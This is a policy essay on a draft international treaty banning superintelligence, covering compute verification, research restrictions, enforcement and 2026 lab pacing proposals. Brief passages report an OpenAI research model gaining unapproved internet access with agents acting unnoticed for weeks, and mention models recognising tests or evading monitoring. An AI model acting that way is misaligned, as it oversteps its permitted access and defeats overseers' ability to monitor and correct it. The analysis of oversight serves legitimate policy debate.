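Once inspectors have located a cluster, they still need to know what its owner does with it. Training a model usually requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished one, so inspectors could install slow cables that let people use existing AI but not train new models. They could also install cameras, measure power use, and rerun some of the owner's declared calculations to see whether the results match. If these measures didn't give enough confidence, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

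Slow cables are less useful now than when they were proposed in 2025. The proposal said that running existing models didn't obviously bring superintelligence much closer, which made the inspectors' job easier. Now that Claude leads a sizeable share of Anthropic's research, a data centre that only ran existing models could still produce forbidden research, so inspectors would need to know what the models were working on. The proposal also warned that monitoring would become harder, and perhaps impossible, if governments waited.

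### Restrictions on research

The draft restricts research into better ways of training general-purpose AI, ways of spreading training across many sites, and improvements to AI chips and how they are made. Some of this work could continue under supervision. The rest would be illegal to do, fund, teach or publish. Research for a particular purpose, such as diagnosing disease or discovering drugs, would remain legal as long as it didn't make AI more capable in general.

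The authors admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but think a limit on computing power can't last without such restrictions. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (June 2026), Scher guessed that criminal penalties and the loss of investment would cut work on frontier AI to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. If progress slowed in proportion, a cut to 10% would stretch the five years in the first row of the table above to 50, and the two years at Epoch AI's rate to 20. The real effect would probably be smaller, because researchers who work in parallel often duplicate one another's efforts.

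Free societies have few precedents for banning ideas. One is American law on nuclear weapon design, which treats information as secret from the moment someone produces it, even if that person has never worked for the government. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, but it dropped the case, so the courts have never settled whether such secrecy violates free speech. Restricting AI research would raise the same question for many more people. According to the draft, the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, and about 70,000 people attend the main conferences.

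### How to detect forbidden research

Research is harder to detect than large training runs. Scher cites Barnett's finding that developers discovered about half of the innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with fewer than eight H100s. Eight H100s is half the size of the largest cluster the draft would leave unmonitored, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret laboratory would eventually want a bigger cluster to test which of its ideas work at scale.

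Scher lists 28 methods, some of which prevent violations rather than detect them. Eight are for projects that nobody has declared.

| Method | What it could reveal | Cost to privacy or science | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting and paying whistleblowers | Secret laboratories and hidden chips | Low | It needs an insider willing to speak |
| Spying on known experts and companies | Suspicious hiring, chip rentals or messages | High, including for innocent people | It misses anyone the agencies haven't thought of |
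| Searching for unknown projects | Secret sites and careless publications | High, because the search is so broad | Research needs few chips and leaves little physical trace |
| Interviews with researchers and officials | What they have worked on since the ban | Moderate | People can lie |
| International search warrants | Notes, code and experiments | High, and it may expose unrelated secrets | Local officials might warn the suspects |
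| Public orders from leaders to report violations | Nothing directly, but informants may come forward | Very low | A leader who is cheating can give the same order |
| Polygraphs and other lie detection | Possible lies | High, because of false accusations | Scientists haven't shown that polygraphs screen people reliably |
| Sting operations | People willing to join or supply a secret project | Moderate, with a risk of entrapment | They catch only people who take the bait |

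Another 12 are for organisations such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, which would have to declare themselves to inspectors because they have the skills to break the rules.

| Method | What it could reveal or prevent | Cost to privacy or science | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI review of all code | Forbidden methods in programs and experiments | Low if the AI reports only violations | Staff could hide code or trick the AI |
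| Auditors who work on site | Suspicious projects | Outsiders see trade secrets | Staff can do the work elsewhere |
| Monitoring software on work computers | Forbidden work by employees | High, because it watches people constantly | It doesn't cover personal devices |
| Secure offices without personal devices | Attempts to avoid monitoring | Very high | Employees eventually go home |
| Registration of research plans | Risky projects before they begin | Delay | Nobody can reliably predict where research will lead |
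| Review before publication | Forbidden results before they spread | Delay and less open science | Cheats wouldn't submit their results |
| Records that inspectors can request | Past violations | Paperwork | Staff can leave things out |
| Signed statements from several employees | Violations that one of them won't cover up | Very low | A well-organised cheat would choose who signs |
| Training in the rules | Accidental violations | Very low | It won't stop deliberate ones |
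| Tests for unexplained improvement in models | Progress from hidden research | Low | Inspectors need the model, which may recognise the tests |
| Checks on chip-design software | Forbidden chip designs | Some trade secrets | It covers only research on chips |
| Checks at chip factories | Chips that are better than the rules allow | Some trade secrets | It covers only research on chips |

Other methods apply to chips that inspectors already monitor. Inspectors could review the code for every large training run for new techniques. Scher considers this especially valuable because it would stop a secret laboratory from testing its discoveries on a large legal cluster. Inspectors could also search training data for forbidden improvements, although nobody yet has a practical way to prove which data a developer used. Software could check power and memory use for signs of an experiment, much as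 cloud companies detect secret cryptocurrency mining. Chips could block any model that isn't on an approved list, but similar locks on music and films have a poor record.

The fifth method, having software read people's exchanges with AI models, would be the most intrusive. AI companies already do this to catch some dangerous uses. Under the agreement, they would also have to look for AI research and convince foreign inspectors that they had checked everything. Software could do most of the reading and pass only suspicious cases to people, but the method would still affect everyone who uses a chatbot, whereas most of the others would affect a few thousand specialists.

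The last three methods are meant to keep dangerous tools away from anyone who would break the agreement. Governments could stop companies from building AI that is good at AI research, for example by limiting computer code to 5% of a model's training data. They could keep existing models of this kind from spreading, though Scher doubts that company security would withstand a determined state. They could also guard today's unpublished training methods and data. This would delay a secret project but not prevent it, because even one employee can remember a useful technique.

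Scher thinks secret data centres are the hardest problem, and AI that can do research makes it worse. A secret project used to need rare experts as well as chips, and the experts might have revealed it. Sufficiently capable AI might replace those experts, so the project would need only chips.

### What works today and what doesn't

Governments could start on much of this now. They already gather intelligence, interview experts, protect whistleblowers and photograph power lines from space. Since 2010 the US securities regulator has paid over $2 billion to people who reported fraud. American nuclear plants have had resident inspectors since 1978, and the IAEA has over 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals at nuclear sites. Inspectors could also do the crudest check, confirming that a cluster is switched off.

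Methods for remotely checking what a working chip is doing are the least developed. The draft cites an estimate that chips able to resist tampering by a competent government would take two to five years to develop, though weaker versions might take only months. The draft, written over a year after that estimate, reports no known significant progress. It expresses hope that engineers could add such mechanisms to existing chips within one or two years of authorities locating the chips. Software that reviews code is already common, but nobody can yet prove to a suspicious foreign government that the software has seen all the code.

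An agreement signed soon would therefore rely on inspectors visiting sites in person and on shutting down whatever they couldn't check. This could work for large training runs, which need big buildings and a lot of power. It would work far less well for research, and Scher concluded in June that it was uncertain how easily countries could verify the restrictions. In 2025 the authors were more confident that the whole agreement would be enough if governments adopted it at once, but AI has since become much better at research.

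### Countries that refuse

The paper estimates that if only the United States and China stopped, the next country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. The agreement therefore has to deal with countries that don't sign, and its main inducement to join is access to hardware. Members could buy AI chips with little difficulty, while non-members would normally be refused both chips and the equipment to make them. This could persuade countries to join for as long as the coalition controlled the supply.

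Trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council would come next. If these failed, or in an emergency, any member could take what the draft calls "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. That member would have to keep the action proportionate, explain it publicly and stop once the danger was over. It couldn't use the threat as an excuse to take territory or change a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate, and the council would review the action afterwards.

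According to the paper, such a threat is already implicit in many treaties, and stating it openly makes it more effective. That may be true, but the trigger is worryingly low. A member needs "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build superintelligence, and under the draft's definitions any unauthorised run above the ceiling counts as trying. Such a run would take a single H100 about 560,000 hours. If renting one costs $2 an hour, the run would cost a little over a million dollars, which many ordinary companies could afford. The proportionality requirement should stop anyone from bombing such a company, but the country planning the strike would be the first to judge what was proportionate.

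Mistakes are also likely, because the evidence for a secret project would often be poor. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons that turned out not to exist, and those weapons would have been easier to find than a few hundred chips. The legal basis is also weak, because the draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack, and lawyers disagree about how far it lets a country strike first.

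The paper cites as precedents a cyberattack and airstrikes on Iran's nuclear programme and the 1998 bombing of Iraq. Neither country had nuclear weapons. It also mentions North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb despite sanctions. A strike on a data centre in China or the United States could start a nuclear war, so the threat of the agreement's harshest penalty is least believable against the two countries most able to build superintelligence.

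Either China or the United States could also obstruct the milder measures. The council must agree unanimously to a surprise inspection, so each country could refuse one on its own territory. Each would still have its own spies, satellites and inspectors at declared sites, and a refusal would be suspicious. But the agreement between them would depend on each country's fear that the other would resume the race.

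That race could restart quickly. A country that wants to leave must give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters. If it kept 100,000 H100s instead, it could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 23 days. The paper considers destroying existing chips, which might force a cheat to spend a decade rebuilding, but concludes that this isn't clearly worth the loss of useful AI. It also mentions devices that would let China and the United States disable each other's data centres. These would make leaving less attractive, though a hacker who gained access to them could do enormous damage.

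### How the ban would end

The agreement has no end date. In the paper that accompanies it, the authors suggest several conditions for relaxing it:

- researchers have solved alignment problems successfully for years,
- there is an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work,
- governments have strong controls on misuse,
- a single, globally monitored project is ready to proceed with caution.

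They add that leaders might also want to deal with unemployment and the concentration of power.

The conditions about alignment are close to the safety condition in the 2025 statement, but stricter in one respect because they require years of success. None of these conditions appears in the treaty itself. The technical body could propose a higher ceiling, which could take effect with the consent of the United States and China even if most scientists objected. The draft doesn't create an independent scientific panel, although the technical body would test new models and could recommend changes based on the results.

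The public would have even less influence. American voters might have some say over joining, because a formal treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate. They would have no say over how the ban ended unless Congress had insisted on one beforehand. Chinese citizens couldn't vote on either decision. Other member countries would attend a review conference every three years, but the council could ignore their advice.

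The same rules could keep the ban in place for too long. Lifting it could be even harder than lifting the whaling ban, because either the United States or China could block any change alone, even if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe and most people wanted it. Negotiators could fix much of this by writing the two conditions of the 2025 statement into the treaty, naming a panel to judge the scientific one and requiring members' legislatures to approve any higher ceiling. The draft's procedure is faster, which matters when tightening a threshold, but loosening one is less urgent.

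### Would it create a world government for AI?

According to the Marketing AI Institute, Dean Ball expects a ban to lead to a government cartel, which he called "the worst possible way to build superintelligence". thezvi's *New statement calls for not building superintelligence* summarises the fear as one of a global organisation "with essentially unchecked power".

The draft avoids some of this. It lets nobody build superintelligence while the ban lasts, so no government would have a monopoly on it. Much safety research could also continue. Each 30-minute training run by Chen and colleagues, even if it ran on 16 H100s, would have used about 1/700 of the compute at which approval is required.

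The technical body's power would also be limited. Both the United States and China could overrule it, and the council could dismiss the body's head. No country would have to accept more than 20 surprise inspections a year, and private companies would keep their data centres.

But Ball's fear applies well to how the ban might end. One suggested condition for lifting it is a globally monitored project to develop advanced AI, which sounds much like the monopoly he fears. The paper doesn't explain who would own the resulting superintelligence or decide what it did. If the United States and China controlled the project as they would control the council, the ban would have postponed the outcome Ball considers worst.

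The power of the two council members over everyone else is also hard to defend. They could amend the agreement by themselves and bind other members to rules those members had never ratified. A country that objected could leave only by giving up its large AI clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. The draft also mentions chips that the council could switch off remotely. India or Brazil might reasonably see this as a cartel of two, although the two would restrain each other.

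The authors accept that a government could abuse central control of AI hardware, supervision of training and lists of researchers. Scher's later paper adds that officials could use some of the 28 methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. For example, a dictator could justify reading citizens' chatbot queries as treaty compliance. Multilateral control of the inspectors would do little to prevent this, because neither the United States nor China would have an obvious reason to object to a third country spying on its own people.

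Their main defence is that the alternative would be worse. Without an agreement, they argue, a company might build a superintelligence that obeyed it, and between one and ten people could then hold more power than anyone in history. This danger is serious, but the argument fits poorly with their belief that developers aren't close to making a superintelligence obey anyone. If they are right about that, the agreement's main benefit is preventing extinction, and its threat to freedom is mostly a drawback to accept in return.

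Supporters also argue that the drawbacks are small. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that governments already regulate a vast number of things and that nuclear treaties didn't produce totalitarianism. The nuclear comparison works fairly well for the parts of the draft that deal with factories and large data centres, which resemble nuclear sites, but badly for monitoring what people ask AI, because enforcing nuclear treaties has hardly ever required monitoring what people do at home.

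The risk to freedom would grow as training methods improved. In the first years, inspectors could concentrate on a few hundred large sites and a few thousand specialists. If research continued in secret and the largest cluster that was safe to leave unmonitored shrank to one chip, inspectors would have to choose between letting the ban fail and monitoring ordinary people's computers.

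## What companies and governments have been willing to accept

Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would each have a veto, and neither has offered to prohibit superintelligence. No leading AI company has asked for a ban either. But in 2026, companies that had kept training larger models after the 2023 pause letter began asking for limits on their own work. On 4 June, Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The companies mostly want limits that also bind their rivals, because a lab that slows down alone falls behind.

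### The employees' letter

"Pacing the Frontier", a letter that lab employees published on 28 July, asked the US government to back an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Nolan reported more than 1,200 signatories the next day, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 by 2 August. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the letter, and OpenAI endorsed it as a company. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes the company's statement that the world will need to pace AI "at some point in the future" if development accelerates enough.

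The letter's signatories ask for the ability to slow development and leave the decision to do so for later. Someone who hopes to build superintelligence soon could sign it, and at least one such person did: Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, a company founded only to build it. Still, a prohibition would need many of the same tools as a slowdown, because inspectors can only enforce limits on things they can measure. The signatures also carry some weight because these employees see models before the public does, and many would probably lose money if development slowed.

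### Amodei's waiting period

In September, Anthropic's chief executive went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers had to slow down so that safety work could keep up (Amodei, 2026). Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk supported him, but policymakers' reactions were mixed, as White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlined possible legislation. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and let independent evaluators work inside their labs. The government could block risky training. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. By METR's latest estimate, AI's time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, so the wait would last between half and four fifths of a doubling period.

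The waiting period would end on a fixed date, whatever scientists had learned by then. If the tests found nothing alarming and the government didn't object, the company could continue even if most scientists still doubted that anyone could control the result. The public would have a say only through the legislature that passed the law.

Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from it, and thinks it can be built safely. He adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Anthropic would therefore continue until it became convinced that safety was impossible, whereas under the 2025 statement, developers would have to wait until scientists agreed that it was possible.

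For now, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research on improving future models, a much shorter wait than its chief executive recommends. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from competitors and investors. Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, and said it would wait longer if its safeguards weren't good enough by then. The company used some of the time to find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its own systems, which is a good argument for delays.

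### OpenAI's limits and how to measure them

On 30 November, the day Anthropic's wait became public, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a different kind of limit. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the labs would agree on a series of thresholds and have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

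OpenAI's proposal is similar in form to the safety condition, because developers would have to produce evidence before going on. If the first threshold came before superintelligence, the plan would amount to a conditional moratorium. But OpenAI doesn't say where that threshold should be, who would check the evidence or what would happen to a lab that ignored the threshold. OpenAI also says that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. This is closer to the public condition than any other company's proposal, but it includes no way for society to make the decision.

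OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, an idea Pachocki had put forward the week before. During pre-training, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge amount of text. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 8 means the model's predictions are as uncertain, on average, as a choice among eight equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

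Anthropic's chief science officer replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The post called loss an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's figures, but gave three drawbacks of basing a limit on it. The first is that loss doesn't measure what models gain from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which they practise tasks such as coding and get rewards for doing them well. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, gives examples from OpenAI's models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137 to o3's 149, so a limit based on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

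Kaplan's second objection is that a company could change its training methods so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. Even without such manipulation, scores are hard to compare because models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 500. If one divides the passage into 250 tokens, its average loss is 2 and its perplexity is about 7.4. If the other divides it into 200 longer tokens, its average loss is 2.5 and its perplexity is about 12.2. Regulators could solve this problem by measuring loss per character, but differences in training data would still affect the scores.

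The third drawback is that limiting only pre-training would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks reinforcement learning is more likely to give models goals their developers didn't intend, and says flawed training tasks contributed to some recent incidents. He would also track models' overall capability after training, their ability to evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research.

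These are strong objections to using loss alone. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that, by OpenAI's own figures, pre-training made little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years apart. A loss limit set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would therefore have allowed most of what OpenAI built until late 2025. Loss may still be a better guide than a compute threshold, because it also reflects improvements in how efficiently companies use their computers. It is mildly encouraging that one company published sensitive figures and its main rival did the same within two weeks.

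| Proposal | What would permit the next step | Who decides | How it differs from the two conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | Left for later, once the tools exist | Governments, with the United States taking the lead | Requires neither condition |
| Amodei's legislation | Risk assessments, outside tests and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days | The government, which could block training | No scientific consensus, and no separate public approval |
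| Anthropic's own rule | 14 days | Anthropic | Requires neither condition |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | Evidence of adequate safeguards at each threshold | The labs, as no outside judge is named | No consensus among independent scientists, and no procedure for consulting the public |
| Kaplan's measures | Results on several measures, used alongside a waiting period | Whoever adopts them | Would give scientists evidence without setting a standard of safety |

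### What OpenAI stopped, and for how long

OpenAI also interrupted its own work. On 7 August it slowed work on Astra, its next model, because it couldn't rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (2026). On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the attack on Hugging Face and the early evidence about Astra as the reasons. Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) that the company moved resources to safety work. OpenAI released Astra 16 days after announcing the pause.

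OpenAI began a broader pause after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Its "Managing frontier AI risk" (November 2026) says the company stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. The company also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. By November, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra instead.

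These episodes show that a leading developer can stop. OpenAI halted its most important work while competing with Anthropic, and it remained one of the two strongest companies afterwards. But the two pauses lasted only about 25 days in total, roughly a seventh of the six months requested in the 2023 letter. OpenAI also chose when to resume. A prohibition could last for years, and the company would not control when it ended.

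A company that wants to stop a model can now do so fairly easily. OpenAI says it can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Knowing when to give the order is harder, as OpenAI found when its agents used the internet for weeks before anyone understood what they were doing.

Competition is the other obstacle. OpenAI says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman had already told staff he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival labs, but agreement looked difficult. Competitors that agree to hold back their products could also break US antitrust law, so the companies might need the government's permission even if they all wanted to stop.

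### The United Nations and the White House

Governments discussed limits at the United Nations in September 2026. Twenty-two of the UN's 193 members joined a non-binding declaration on keeping AI under human control, and the secretary-general, António Guterres, called for pacing. Human control is only part of the safety condition. A company that believes it can control a superintelligence could endorse the principle and keep building one.

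President Trump rejected international control of AI. In the same month, Altman asked the UN Security Council for shared standards, and OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and incident reports, with the United States in the lead. OpenAI was asking for more international coordination than Trump seemed willing to accept, although shared standards would be far weaker than the inspections in the draft treaty.

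On 29 September Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu, in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories consider the accord "morally binding" and leave open the possibility of a later law, according to *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026).

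That summary is harsh but mostly fair. The accord has some uses, because Amodei says it advocates steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators, and Altman cited it as a basis for discussing perplexity limits. But it doesn't require anyone to delay superintelligence until a condition is met. The companies that signed it were already promising most of what it advocates, so their signatures are little evidence of how they would respond to a ban.

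### What Trump and Xi agreed

The firmest result of the talks between the United States and China is a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which the White House included in a written fact sheet. The US government announced the hotline and a regular dialogue on AI after the September summit, as Axios reported in "U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions" (September 2026). Both are commitments to talk, and neither limits what either country may build.

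The November talks in Shenzhen produced larger claims with less evidence to support them. Trump said afterwards that he and Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's "The AI arms race has a new front" (December 2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included this agreement, according to Voice of America's "US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI..." (November 2026).

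In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This promise is narrower than the one Bessent described, but it is firmer because both governments included it in their written accounts of the meeting.

Hotlines can lead to stronger agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set one up in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests that August. But they did not agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972. A similar delay would be far too long for AI if either Amodei or his critics are right about the speed of progress.

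### Would stopping hand the lead to China?

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had lagged the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. This fits the estimate by Scher and his colleagues at MIRI that a pause by the United States alone would gain only about six months. Trump's claim that the United States leads "by a lot" is harder to reconcile with either figure. However, a seven-month lead means more than it used to, because time horizons grow almost fourfold in that time at METR's latest rate.

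A US pause might gain more than six months, because Chinese developers partly depend on American ones. They can train their models on the outputs of stronger American models, a practice called distillation, but they would have nothing better to copy if American companies stopped producing stronger models. Amodei wants a crackdown on distillation, according to Willison.

Chinese developers also need American chips. Since 19 November, a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, including data centres abroad. Moonshot, one of China's leading AI companies, expects that losing access to these chips entirely would double the time between its major releases to a year or more, according to unnamed sources cited by The Business Times ("US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development", November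 2026). If every Chinese company slowed to half its current speed, a six-month lead would last a year. But Moonshot has a reason to exaggerate the harm, and China would have a strong incentive to make more of its own chips.

The argument about China is therefore strong against a years-long US ban but weak against a pause of a few months. It doesn't apply to a ban that both countries obey and can verify. If the US stopped alone, the race could also become more dangerous, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, because several Chinese companies are close competitors.

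The argument also assumes that whoever builds superintelligence first will control it. Trump's remark that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" makes sense only on that assumption, and Amodei's worry about authoritarian states mostly depends on it too. If nobody could control the system, it would matter much less which country built it.

China says it wants international rules. In 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and it has long favoured a central role for the United Nations. But the proposed organisation is meant to spread AI's benefits as well as manage its risks, and China's support for "human control" doesn't commit it to stopping anything. Its public statements don't show whether it would accept a mutual prohibition with inspectors in its data centres, and Trump's rejection of international control has given it little need to say.

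### The charge of regulatory capture

Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's November proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called them "regulatory capture", Axios reported in "AI leaders beg" (December 2026). Regulatory capture happens when companies get a regulator to serve their interests instead of the public's, often by writing rules that their smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

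It is reasonable to suspect that Anthropic would like rules that keep every company in its current place. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observed in September that Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Audits and embedded evaluators could protect its position, because a cost of, for example, $20 million a year would be trivial for Anthropic but could ruin a start-up.

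The waiting period is much harder to explain this way. Anthropic applies it only to models that advance the frontier, so a company that is behind could keep working at full speed and narrow the gap. A law with the same scope would burden the leaders most. Legislators could address the other burdens by exempting small developers, and could let an independent agency design the tests. Amodei's motives matter less than whether the final law includes such protections.

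Karpf also asked whether the industry should regulate itself at all. That is a good objection to the White House accord and to OpenAI's current limits, but a weaker one to the November legislation, which would give the government the power to stop a training run. A prohibition would be an odd form of regulatory capture because it would keep these companies from building the product they most want to build, although it would also protect their existing models from much better competitors.

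### The charge that pacing is too weak

Other critics say companies are offering far too little. In September, the Future of Life Institute demanded immediate limits on recursive self-improvement, while Anthropic's rule delays the use of a new model in that work by only two weeks. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had earlier complained that Amodei wanted to slow down to 50 km/h when the driver needed to stop. After reading about the two-week delay, he changed Amodei's preferred speed in the analogy to 85 km/h.

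Häggström assumes, optimistically in his view, that Claude would need six more generations after self-improvement takes off to reach the level he fears. A 14-day wait before each generation would add at most 84 days in total. The real delay would probably be shorter, because Anthropic's researchers could keep using the previous model during each wait. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, which is long enough for a government to react but short for solving a problem that scientists have no reliable method for.

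Amodei calls the 14-day wait a "first small step" and says it may get longer. A defender of pacing can add that even a short wait gives evaluators time to test a model before it influences its successor, and that companies and regulators need practice at enforcing limits. This is a fair defence of the legislation, which would let the government block training if the tests went badly. It is a weaker defence of Anthropic's own rule, because the company can change that rule whenever it likes. In January, Anthropic will have to decide whether its safeguards are good enough to start training the next model, which will be an early test of how seriously it takes its promises.
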